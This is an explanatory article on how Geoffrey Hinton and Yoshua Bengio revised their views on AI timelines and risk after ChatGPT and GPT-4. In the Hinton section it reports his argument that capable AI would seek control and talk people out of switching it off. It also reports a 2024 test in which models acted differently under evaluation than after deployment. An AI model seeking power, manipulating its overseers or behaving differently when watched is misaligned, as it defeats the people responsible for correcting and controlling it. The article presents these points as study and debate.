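# How prominent AI researchers changed their minds after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and who did not

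## What language models could do, and what researchers expected, before ChatGPT

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. In the months after ChatGPT's release, several well-known researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) said publicly that they had been wrong, either about how soon machines might match people or about how dangerous such machines might be. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, and Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, kept his views. Some staff at the AI companies had come to expect fast progress years earlier and had little to revise.

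People still disagree about why some researchers changed their minds after ChatGPT. Some of them learned something about machines from it. But ChatGPT also made AI front-page news, and publicity can change what people talk about even when they have learned nothing new. Judging between these explanations requires some knowledge of how the systems work, what they could already do by 2022, and what researchers expected of them.

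### From predicting text to following instructions

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. A neural network is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. During training, a program feeds the network a stretch of writing, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The lower that probability, the larger the penalty. The program shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, then moves on to the next stretch. The trained network writes by picking a likely next token, adding it to the text and repeating. It learns grammar and arithmetic to the extent that they help it predict,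 without anyone programming them in.

Scaling means improving a language model by increasing its size, training data and computing power, without a new design. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, traces the rapid growth in model size from 100 million parameters in an early model to 1.5 billion in GPT-2, 17 billion in the largest predecessor it lists and 175 billion in GPT-3. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) reports that the training text also grew, from 40 gigabytes for GPT-2 to 570 for GPT-3. The method hardly changed. Brown and colleagues had reason to expect larger models to perform better, because earlier work had found that the penalty for poor predictions fell along a smooth curve as models grew, and a lower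 penalty tends to go with better results on language tasks.

GPT-3 could do new jobs without further training, which many found odd. Until then, getting a language model to do a particular job had usually meant training it further on thousands of examples of that job. Brown and colleagues instead gave the model a few dozen worked examples as text (an English sentence and its French translation, say), then one more English sentence, and let it continue. The model's parameters did not change. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction and 71.2% with examples, which was then the best result for a model answering without documents to consult. The larger models in the series often gained more from examples than the small ones did. GPT-3 did poorly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, and on some reading comprehension tests.

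A raw text predictor is still an awkward tool. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example in which GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with a list of similar requests, starting with one to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. The response is plausible as a prediction, because a line like that on a web page may well be part of a list of similar lines, but it is useless as an answer. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's research on making models do what people intend, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is "very different" from carrying out a user's task safely and well.

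*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's remedy, instruction tuning with human feedback, which had three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model to score higher. The datasets were small by the field's standards, with roughly 13,000 prompts for the first step and a little over 30,000 for each of the others.

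The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the tuned model, InstructGPT, to those of the untuned GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and still 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the answer had to stay within a supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT could still make up facts or miss a false premise in a question. They also noted that the method fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers instructing them, rather than to human values more broadly.

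OpenAI suggested that tuning "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but users had trouble getting out of it, and pointed out that tuning took less than 2% of the computing power and data used in the original training. That makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove it, because a small amount of training could in principle teach a model something new, and OpenAI was describing its own system. If OpenAI is broadly right, much of what startled people in ChatGPT had existed for some time in models that most of them had never used.

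### What the field expected

Before 2022, researchers commonly expected human-level AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to be at least decades away, and median estimates in surveys of researchers were similar. Few doubted that neural networks had become very good at perception and quick pattern-matching, but slow, deliberate reasoning seemed out of reach. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning System 2 and fast intuition System 1. Many researchers thought System 2 would require new ideas.

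One such idea was to combine neural networks with older techniques of logic and search. A panel of experts convened by Stanford University's AI100 study wrote in *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) that combining machine learning with "more traditional reasoning" would probably remain "a winning recipe". Its example was a crossword program that had topped a tournament's leaderboard through speed, though it made more mistakes than the human champions. The panel also listed energy use and carbon emissions among the limits of very large models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the field, argued more bluntly in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) did best where rough-and-ready results were good enough.

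The three laureates were more hopeful about neural networks, and they still agreed enough to write their Turing lecture together. That lecture, *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021), treated learning representations from data as the essence of intelligence, an approach it described as inspired by the brain. Bengio and LeCun told Communications of the ACM that they saw no reason why deep learning could not be made to reason. Bengio added that enlarging existing networks would not be enough and that researchers should borrow more from biology. The three men's later quarrel therefore did not start from a disagreement about whether to build AI with neural networks.

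A minority of researchers expected larger models to keep improving. At a workshop on GPT-3 that Tamkin and colleagues wrote up in February 2021, participants found it remarkable that the model's abilities had come merely from greater size and more text, and several thought the trend would continue in much larger models. Sceptics were looking at the same model. Researchers could extrapolate from the smooth improvement with scale or conclude from GPT-3's failures on inference tests that an ingredient was missing, and no experiment in 2021 settled the matter.

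### The models and the two letters

The events that the rest of the story turns on fall within three years.

- June 2020: OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3, about two weeks after publishing the paper on it. They reached it through a programming interface, with no chat window.
- April 2022: Google described PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, roughly three times as many as GPT-3. The public could not use it at the time.
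- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, free to anyone with an account. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "early demo of what's possible", in words that The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* (2022) reported.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4, without disclosing its size.
- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published what became known as the pause letter.
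- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk.

ChatGPT was a smaller technical step than its reception might suggest. OpenAI (2022) said in the launch post that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, but had added training conversations in which human trainers played both the user and the assistant. The underlying model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. The dialogue format brought some visible gains. When told that Christopher Columbus came to the United States in 2015, InstructGPT described how excited he had been to visit, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506 and then played along. OpenAI also warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers.

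Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published eight days after GPT-4 was released, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, publicly and verifiably. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols that independent auditors could check. The letter's premise was that current systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", citing OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and an early study of the model by Sébastien Bubeck and co-authors. It did not ask for a halt to AI research in general, and Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) added that products already on the market could stay there.

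On 29 March, Bengio signed the open letter calling for an AI pause, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), published by his institute, Mila. The entrepreneur Elon Musk, Marcus and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, also signed it. When the letter had 1,125 signatories, three were researchers from Google's sister company DeepMind and none were from OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio, business leaders and scientists call for AI pause*. The total later passed 31,000.

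The second text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, asks for much less than the pause letter but makes a stronger claim. It holds that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no date, proposes no measures and makes no claim about any existing model. Hinton and Bengio head the list of signatories. Below them are Altman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, whose companies the pause letter was meant to stop. Russell signed both texts. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories at release. LeCun was not among them, and on the day of publication neither was Marcus, as The Decoder's *Existential risk* noted.

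Marcus had argued that deep learning was running into a wall, yet he signed the first letter and wanted the field's largest experiments halted. People can worry about a technology partly because they think it is unreliable. Signing the Statement does not show exactly what a person believes either. A commenter in the thread *Statement on AI Extinction* on the forum LessWrong reported that the security expert Bruce Schneier had posted something like a retraction after signing. He had paid attention to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and had passed over the word "extinction". A statement with so little detail can attract many signatories whose opinions differ somewhat.

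### Three beliefs, and the willingness to voice them

Researchers described as "changing their minds about AI" may have changed any of several kinds of belief. A capability belief is about what present systems can do and why. Bengio states one in *Yoshua Bengio wants neural nets that reason* when he writes of deep learning, "I believe we're missing something". A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach some stated level, usually human level. A risk belief is about how likely AI is to cause grave harm, whenever it comes. The gravest harm in these debates is existential, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

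Suppose that in 2021 a researcher expects human-level AI in fifty years and thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. She tries ChatGPT and decides that it only imitates reasoning, as she thought GPT-3 did. But she sees the money and talent it is drawing into the field, expects somebody to find the missing piece sooner, and cuts her estimate from fifty years to fifteen. Her timeline has changed, but her view of what the models can do and her estimate of the risk have not. She may well sound more frightened, though, because she now expects the same danger within her lifetime.

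She may also have been frightened for years and kept it to herself. Willingness to speak publicly is separate from all three beliefs, and depends on things like an employer's patience and colleagues' ridicule. The Center for AI Safety said it published the Statement partly because it can be hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a public list would let people see how many others shared it. This makes public statements from the spring of 2023 hard to interpret. An update is a change in how strongly someone believes a claim, but outsiders can only compare what the person said before and after, so a long-held worry voiced for the first time looks much like a new one.

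It is similarly hard to identify what caused a change of mind. One possible cause is capability evidence, an observation from which a person learns something new about what a system can do. Another is salience, the amount of attention a fact draws, whether or not it is new. ChatGPT could supply either. A developer who had worked with InstructGPT, an early version of which OpenAI had offered to customers since January 2021, learned fairly little from ChatGPT about what machines could do, so sudden alarm from that developer in December 2022 would suggest salience. A linguist who had never used a language model could make a real discovery in the first hour with the chatbot. It therefore matters which earlier models each person had used, and whether they can name something a model did that had seemed impossible before.

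## Geoffrey Hinton and the comparison of digital and biological learning

Geoffrey Hinton had worked at Google since 2013, so he had seen far more of language models than most of the people whom ChatGPT startled. He has described something one of those models did that shocked him, and he has explained in lectures and interviews the argument that changed his mind. That argument is mostly about hardware, and its soundness does not depend on OpenAI having released a chatbot.

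### Fifty years of imitating the brain

Hinton took a degree in experimental psychology and began a doctorate in AI at Edinburgh in 1972, when neural networks were unfashionable. According to TIME, he had always believed that the brain was better than the machines he and others were building, and that making the machines more like the brain would improve them. In *The godfather of AI*, a Spectator interview (Lazarus, 2023), he says that for "49 of the 50 years" he worked on the subject, he thought brains were better.

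The belief shaped his research. In a lecture for the US National Science Foundation's *CISE Distinguished Lecture Series*, some time before 2023, he presented GLOM, a design for a vision system that would see objects as people do, as wholes made of parts. He said he mainly wanted to find out how the brain works and that useful engineering came out of the attempt. He also had a practical reason for imitating people. Changes to a picture of a panda that are too small for a person to notice can make a standard image-recognition network label it an ostrich. A network that worked more like a person would at least make mistakes that people could anticipate. When the host asked about models as large as GPT-3, Hinton said he expected the biggest advances to come from small-scale work, though he accepted that models improve as they grow from a billion parameters to a trillion.

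Hinton had accordingly thought that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", he told The New York Times in an interview also quoted in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). Joshua Rothman, who profiled him for The New Yorker, remembered an even longer estimate, of perhaps 100 years, in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, a radio programme from late 2023. With that much time, Hinton saw little reason to worry. He objected to autonomous weapons and feared that governments would use AI to spread fake news, but he told Lazarus that he had "always kind of ignored" the possibility of AI wiping out humanity.

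### The resignation and the new timeline

The New York Times reported on 1 May 2023 that Hinton, then 75, was leaving Google, having given notice in April. He had not signed the pause letter. In a passage of the article that *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces, he explained that he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had resigned.

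Hinton denied on Twitter the same day that he had left in protest against Google, as some readers had assumed. He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, which had "acted very responsibly". He gave Lazarus three reasons for leaving. The first was his age, since he was finding detailed technical work harder. He also thought that praise for Google would be more credible from an outsider, and that employees censor themselves even when nobody asks them to. *Quoting Geoffrey Hinton Leaving Google MIT Technology Review* collects similar remarks that he had already made to MIT Technology Review. TIME reported that Google offered him a policy role, which he turned down because policy had never interested him.

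Hinton's resignation is weak evidence of how alarmed he was, because he was 75 and struggling to remember technical details, and might well have retired that spring anyway. His forecasts are better evidence, and they had begun to shift before he left. In a CBS interview in March 2023, he said that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less.

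Hinton said on 3 May 2023, according to Improve the News' *Geoffrey Hinton*, that digital intelligence could overtake ours within 5 to 20 years. He was unsure of this range. In *We've discovered the secret of immortality*, a Guardian interview reprinted by Technology Times, Hern (2023) reports that Hinton would not rule out a year or two, or 100 years. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, complained that discussion of his warning focused on how afraid he was and how many experts agreed with him, and ignored how confident he was. His forecast has been fairly stable since. In April 2025 he gave a range of 4 to 19 years, which PPC Land called a significant acceleration, but that range covers 2029 to 2044, while the earlier one covered 2028 to 2043.

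Hinton was less consistent about the models of the day. In a BBC interview quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI*, he said that they were not more intelligent than people, "as far as I can tell". Later that year, he told Rothman that they "might already be as good as us".

### PaLM explains a joke

When Lazarus asked what had changed, Hinton started with PaLM, Google's large language model, "which could explain why a joke was funny". He said this shocked him, and he came to think that such systems might be a much better form of intelligence and, if so, would replace us.

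*Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022) announced the model on 4 April 2022 and included one of these explanations. The researchers gave PaLM two worked examples and then a new joke about a whale, which relied on "pod" meaning both a group of whales and, at Google, a large cluster of chips. PaLM explained the pun correctly. According to The Decoder's *Google PaLM*, neither the joke nor its explanation was in the training data, so the model could not simply have been repeating a memorized answer.

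GPT-3 was worse at explaining jokes. In another of Google's test jokes, the narrator gets excited at the smell of food and alert when the doorbell rings, while the narrator's girlfriend is ecstatic to see someone she last saw five hours ago. PaLM's explanation was that the joke is about dogs. When somebody tried the same joke on GPT-3, its explanation was that people can be different and still compatible.

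Hinton therefore had some evidence of what PaLM could do, but not much. Google chose which jokes to show, and its announcement gave no success rate. Most adults can explain a pun, so the example could hardly show that PaLM was better than a brain. But it could show Hinton that PaLM had acquired an ability he apparently took as a sign of understanding, even though it lacked the part-and-whole structure he had been trying to design into GLOM. His reason for thinking that digital systems might be better than brains came instead from his work on a kind of computer that nobody had yet built at scale.

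### Mortal and immortal computers

In 2022 Hinton was looking for a way to run neural networks on very little power. By his figures the brain has about 100 trillion connections and runs on about 30 watts, whereas Google used 6,144 specialised chips to train PaLM. Digital computers use a lot of power partly because they represent every number in exact zeros and ones, and because manufacturers must make every chip of a given type behave identically.

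An analog circuit can do the same arithmetic with less energy. A voltage can represent the activity of a neuron, and the conductance of a component can represent the strength of a connection, or weight. The current through the component is then the product of the two, and joining several wires adds their currents. These two operations cover most of what a neural network has to calculate, but analog circuits have the drawback that no two are quite alike.

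This makes the usual training method hard to use. Backpropagation starts from the error in a network's output and works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to it. This requires an accurate description of what the circuit computed on the way forward, which nobody has for a circuit full of slightly irregular components. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm for Training Deep Neural Networks* (Hinton, 2022), presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2022, proposed an alternative. The network processes real and fake data in separate forward passes, and each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the fake, so no error signal has to travel backwards.

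The method worked on small problems. Analytics India Magazine reported an error rate of 1.4% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, about as good as backpropagation, and comparable results on a set of small photographs. Hinton hoped it might eventually train networks with a trillion parameters on a few watts. TechTalks' *What is the “forward-forward” algorithm, Geoffrey Hinton’s new AI technique?* (2022) pointed out that the method was still at an early experimental stage.

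The weights that a network learns in this way on analog hardware suit the peculiarities of one circuit and would be useless in any other. Hinton called this mortal computation because "it dies with the hardware", a phrase that *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes from his paper. Ordinary software is immortal in the same sense, since anyone with a copy of the program and its weights can run it on another machine.

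He explained the consequences in "Two Paths to Intelligence", a public lecture in Cambridge on 25 May 2023 whose abstract appears in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). A mortal computer can pass on its knowledge only by having a younger machine observe its outputs and learn to mimic them, much as a pupil learns from a teacher. Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process". People cannot speed this up by copying connection strengths, because every brain is wired differently and one person's strengths would be useless in another's brain.

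Identical digital copies can take that shortcut. Suppose *n* copies of a network start with the same weights *w*, and each studies different data. The first copy's data calls for a change Δ₁ to the weights, the second copy's for Δ₂, and so on. Every copy then adopts the new weights

*w* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / *n*

If each copy takes a single step of the simplest training method on an equal amount of data, averaging the copies gives exactly the result one copy would have reached by taking a step on all the data at once. If the copies train separately for many steps before averaging, the result is only approximately the same. In both cases, each copy benefits from data it never processed. In a BBC interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Hinton compared this to having 10,000 people, so that "whenever one person learned something, everybody automatically knew it". Sharing learning this way requires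 the copies to carry out the same computation, which they can do because digital hardware is precise, though that precision is expensive.

His last premise was that backpropagation scales much better than any learning procedure found so far for analog hardware. Digital systems therefore use more energy, but they can pool experience and use the better algorithm. He concluded in his abstract that big digital systems probably acquire knowledge far better than brains do and could soon be much cleverer than people.

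Hinton also supported this by comparing sizes. Hamilton (2023) reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* that Hinton put the technology behind ChatGPT at between 500 billion and a trillion connections, at most a hundredth of the brain's 100 trillion, and said that GPT-4 nevertheless knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. He suggested that it might have a "much better learning algorithm". But a language model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it may know more facts than a person and still learn less from each page. Hinton answered that a trained model can pick up new things very quickly. GPT-3 had shown this by translating from a few examples, but a person who does the same has read far less beforehand.

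### How much the copies share

A rough calculation shows why the contrast struck him. A network with one trillion 16-bit weights contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. At 100 gigabits a second, one copy of the network could send all its weights to another in under three minutes.

Speech is much slower. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) compared recordings of native speakers of 17 languages reading short texts aloud. Multiplying syllables per second by the average information in a syllable gave roughly 39 bits a second for all the languages. At that rate, 1.6 × 10¹³ bits would take about 13,000 years of uninterrupted talking. According to Stellar Moments, an unofficial summary of a later lecture, Hinton made a similar comparison between the 100 or so bits in a sentence and the billion bits that two digital agents can share by averaging.

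The 13,000-year figure is a poor measure of knowledge. Weights store knowledge inefficiently, and engineers often cut them from 16 bits to 4 with little loss of performance, which alone would reduce the figure to about 3,250 years. A bigger problem is that the receiving copy already has most of what the sender knows. Suppose one copy trains on a 100,000-word book and sends out its new weights. The message is still 1.6 × 10¹³ bits long, about three million times the length of the book as plain text (about 5 million bits), and the copy cannot have learned more from the book than the book contains.

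In speech, a syllable instead counts for more bits when it is harder to predict from the one before, as CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* explains. The count does not depend on what the listener can do with the sentence. A driver who hears that the bridge is closed receives perhaps 50 bits, but she may replan the whole day because she already knows the roads.

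Hinton is still right that digital copies have the advantage of learning in parallel. Ten thousand copies can train on ten thousand collections of documents and share what each one learns, whereas ten thousand human readers would have to teach one another. But this sharing happens in training. The chatbots of 2023 did not change their weights as they talked to users, so a copy could not pass on information from a conversation unless the company later trained on it. Hinton's picture of 10,000 people with a common memory describes a training run well but could mislead readers about ChatGPT in use.

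### How much was new in 2023

Almost none of this depended on events in 2023. People had been copying software exactly for decades, and pooling was established practice too. In the April 2022 Google post that presented the whale joke, Narang and Chowdhery wrote that Google had trained PaLM on two large clusters of chips with data parallelism, in which copies of a model process different data and combine the resulting changes. They described the forms of parallelism used within each cluster as "standard".

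Hinton had also stated his main premise publicly before he raised the alarm. In December 2022 he told the NeurIPS audience that with digital computers "the knowledge is immortal", according to a ZDNet report that ArnoldIT's *Mortal Computation* (2022) quotes. He was then recommending research on mortal machines. He expected "a completely different type of computer" to appear within some years and work alongside digital ones, and he said computer scientists disliked the idea because it attacked one of their foundational principles, according to the same report as cited by New Savanna (2022). Five months later he used the same contrast between digital and mortal machines to explain why people should worry.

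Other researchers have drawn the opposite lesson from this comparison. The paper *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence may need inseparable hardware and software, as in living things. The contrast between the two kinds of computer cannot settle which will be more intelligent, because that also depends on how well each kind learns.

That is probably where Hinton's view shifted. As long as he believed that the brain had a better learning procedure than backpropagation, he could regard copying weights as a convenience that a brain-like computer could do without. By early 2023 he had reasons to doubt that the brain's procedure was better. PaLM, which was trained with backpropagation, had done more than he expected, and neither he nor anyone else had found a procedure for analog hardware that scaled as well. He could then have reached a new conclusion by combining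 facts he had known for years. This is a respectable way to change one's mind, though it isn't clearly a case of either capability evidence or salience.

Accounts differ on when Hinton's view changed. The New York Times wrote that it changed in 2022, as Google and OpenAI built systems using much larger amounts of data. TIME described a "slow eureka moment" during February 2023. Noema dated an "epiphany" to the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Hinton told the Guardian, in a remark that Fortune (2023) quoted, that he had realised "very recently" that big models were much better than the brain.

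PaLM's joke explanations had been public since April 2022, and Hinton, as a Google employee, may have seen them sooner. If they had immediately convinced him that digital intelligence was superior, it would be odd for him to promote brain-like hardware that December. More plausibly, the joke explanations changed his view of what AI could do in 2022, and thinking about hardware changed his views on timelines and risk in early 2023, which would fit TIME's word "slow". However, the evidence consists of recollections given to journalists afterward, and nobody has published a dated note in which he worked out the argument.

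ChatGPT appeared in the middle of this period. Hinton can't have learned much from it about what chatbots could do, since he told Lazarus that Google had had them "quite a long time ago" and had behaved responsibly by not releasing them. But he did learn something about the companies, because once Microsoft had ChatGPT, he said, Google "had to put these things out there". Someone who had relied on the leading company to be cautious would have had reason to worry more, even if the models didn't surprise them.

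### From learning better to taking control

A system could learn faster than any person and still have no tendency to seize power, so Hinton's warning requires more than an argument about ability. Rothman asked him directly why such systems would decide to take control. Hinton first answered by repeating a European official's quip that people had made such a mess of things that the machines might as well take over.

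His serious answer was that an AI system must be able to set itself sub-goals to pursue a large goal effectively, just as someone who wants to fly home must first get to an airport. Having more control helps with almost any goal, so he expected a capable system to infer this quickly and seek control. He gave Lazarus the example of a baby learning to control his mother by repeatedly dropping a spoon for her to pick up. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that he acknowledged AI lacks people's built-in drives for food, shelter and survival. He thought the ability to create sub-goals would be enough without them.

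The reasoning is plausible for a system with an open-ended goal and few limits on its actions. It is weaker for one that stops after completing a narrow task, because acquiring power takes effort and may interfere with the work. Hinton cited no experiment in 2023 that showed a model seeking control. *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983* (Wright, 2026) describes a 2024 test in which Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, deliberately gave models conflicting aims. Several models followed their evaluators' wishes more often while under evaluation than after deployment. The test suggests that models can deceive people in pursuit of a goal, which is one part of Hinton's argument, but it does not show that they seek power in general.

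Hinton also argued from evolution. If several highly capable systems existed, the one best at copying itself would displace the others, and he saw no reason why being kind to humans would help it. This assumes that systems can copy themselves without permission and that their developers do not choose which ones survive. In the abstract of another lecture, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he wrote more hopefully that digital intelligences did not evolve and so should be less prone to religion and war. He also wrote that if a superintelligence ever wanted control, people probably could not stop it, so the most urgent research question was how to make sure it never wanted to.

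Hinton told Lazarus that he knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, that of a baby and its mother, and that it depended on the mother's inborn concern for the child. Ministers who direct teams of more intelligent scientists are a fair and common counterexample, but the difference in intelligence between them is small, and Hinton was talking about systems much more intelligent than any human.

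The most common objection is that people could switch a dangerous machine off, or keep it away from any equipment it might misuse. Hinton answered that the machine would talk them out of it. At a conference in May 2023, he said that models have read all the novels and everything Machiavelli wrote, and that a much more intelligent system could get people to pull levers it could not reach. Hogg (2023) reported in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’* that he was still giving this answer in October. Wright notes that several studies have since found language models more persuasive than humans. But changing someone's opinion in an experiment is much easier than getting a guard to break a rule he knows is there to prevent such manipulation, and manipulating a group of people who must all agree before anything happens is harder still. LeCun thinks that researchers understand their models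 well enough to avoid large, harmful surprises.

Lazarus pressed Hinton for the probability that AI would kill billions of people. Hinton did not want to give a number, but then offered what he called a "very sloppy" summary of Pascal, which was that with two alternatives and very little understanding, "you should say 50 per cent". The trouble is that the answer depends on how one lists the alternatives. Someone who distinguishes between extinction, loss of control without extinction, and neither would give extinction one chance in three on the same evidence.

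## Yoshua Bengio and the revised date for human-level AI

Yoshua Bengio settled on the same range for human-level AI as Hinton, 5 to 20 years, but Hinton's argument about hardware played only a small part in his estimate. Bengio had spent years trying to get neural networks to reason. In early 2023 he saw GPT-4 get better at reasoning without, as far as he could tell, any of the new ideas he had thought necessary. He described his change of mind in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. The essay is a recollection, like Hinton's accounts, but readers can check much of it against what Bengio published in the preceding months.

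### An argument he accepted in 2019

When a journalist asked Bengio in January 2016 whether AI was advancing worryingly fast, he replied that some people were "grossly overestimating" its progress and that the machines were "still so stupid", as Knight (2016) reported in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* He worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs than about computers taking over. He thought machines were still far from understanding language, which he said would mean reading a paragraph and answering any question about it reasonably, as a person would.

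Many of his peers also thought human-level AI was far off. Bengio was one of the researchers interviewed in Ford's *Architects of Intelligence*, and the group's average guess for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive was 2099, according to Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI*. Most of them guessed anonymously, so Bengio's own guess, if he gave one, is unknown.

Bengio had heard warnings by then. David Krueger, whose master's degree he supervised, had worried about AI catastrophe since his student days. In Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview from autumn 2023, Bengio admitted that he "didn't really pay too much attention". In 2019 he read a preprint of *Human Compatible*, in which Stuart Russell argues that a very capable machine could do great harm without being hostile if its goals differed from what people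 wanted. Russell compares people's position to that of gorillas, which humans are driving towards extinction as a side effect of pursuing other things.

Bengio accepted this argument "intellectually", he wrote, but had not taken in what it meant for his own career. That year he also took part in a public debate between Russell and LeCun about whether capable machines would seek power as a means to other ends. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, which archived the exchange, praised Bengio's work as facilitator. The later *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* often agreed with Russell and Bengio but doubted that anybody had significantly changed their mind.

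So Bengio knew the case for worrying three years before ChatGPT, but he carried on with his research for several reasons. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He expected society to benefit greatly from AI long before it became dangerous. He also thought that machines built that far in the future would probably work so differently from present ones that nobody could design safety measures for them yet. All of these reasons depended on human-level AI being far off.

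### Looking for failures, then finding fewer

Bengio first responded to ChatGPT by looking for its failures. He found unusual cases in which its output was incoherent and concluded that it was still a long way from System 2 reasoning. TIME reported that he had a "visceral" reaction to the chatbot, but what he published at the time better fits the essay's more skeptical account. *Hopes for 2023* (Bengio, Kim and colleagues), a New Year collection, appeared about four weeks after ChatGPT. In his contribution, Bengio still maintained that "simply scaling up is not going to fill the gap". He pointed out that people learn a new video game with far less practice than a network needs and are fairly good at telling causes from effects. He added that next-word prediction did not make text generators keep track of concepts and how they relate.

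Within a month or two of ChatGPT's release, Bengio grew increasingly impressed. He came to think the best systems had largely mastered language and were essentially passing the Turing test, which a machine passes if people chatting with it by text cannot tell it from a person. ChatGPT still invented facts and contradicted itself, but in most cases it produced at least "the appearance of reasoning". He told The New Yorker Radio Hour that he and most of his colleagues had expected this level of competence in perhaps 10 or 20 years, and human-level intelligence in perhaps 50.

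ChatGPT could usually meet the standard Bengio had set for a machine in 2016, answering questions about a paragraph sensibly. He set that standard seven years before he became alarmed, so he cannot have chosen it to justify his alarm. However, he cited no formal Turing test, and people can easily overrate a fluent chatbot.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and Bengio found its progress on System 2 abilities "apparent". He had a theory that implied these abilities should not have improved much.

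### Why GPT-4 was a problem for his research programme

The theory appears in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, which Bengio published with his doctoral student Edward Hu that same March. They divide reasoning into two jobs. One is to hold a model of the world, which should be as compact as possible so that its pieces can be reused in new situations. The other is inference, the search for answers that fit the model. Go shows how different the two jobs are. A few simple rules describe the game completely, but playing it at champion level takes a very large neural network.

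A language model does both jobs with one network. Enlarging the network should help with inference, but it can also produce a needlessly complicated model of the world, which fails on unfamiliar cases. Bengio and Hu thought "further scaling is unlikely to resolve these reliability issues". They cited the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that had identified tasks on which larger models did worse. Many of these tasks involved some form of reasoning.

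Their remedy was to train the world model and the inference network separately. The inference network would train on questions put to the world model, and since a computer can generate unlimited questions of this kind, the network could grow very large without running out of examples. Bengio's group had developed a method for this called generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which build an answer in small random steps and learn to produce a range of good answers instead of a single best guess.

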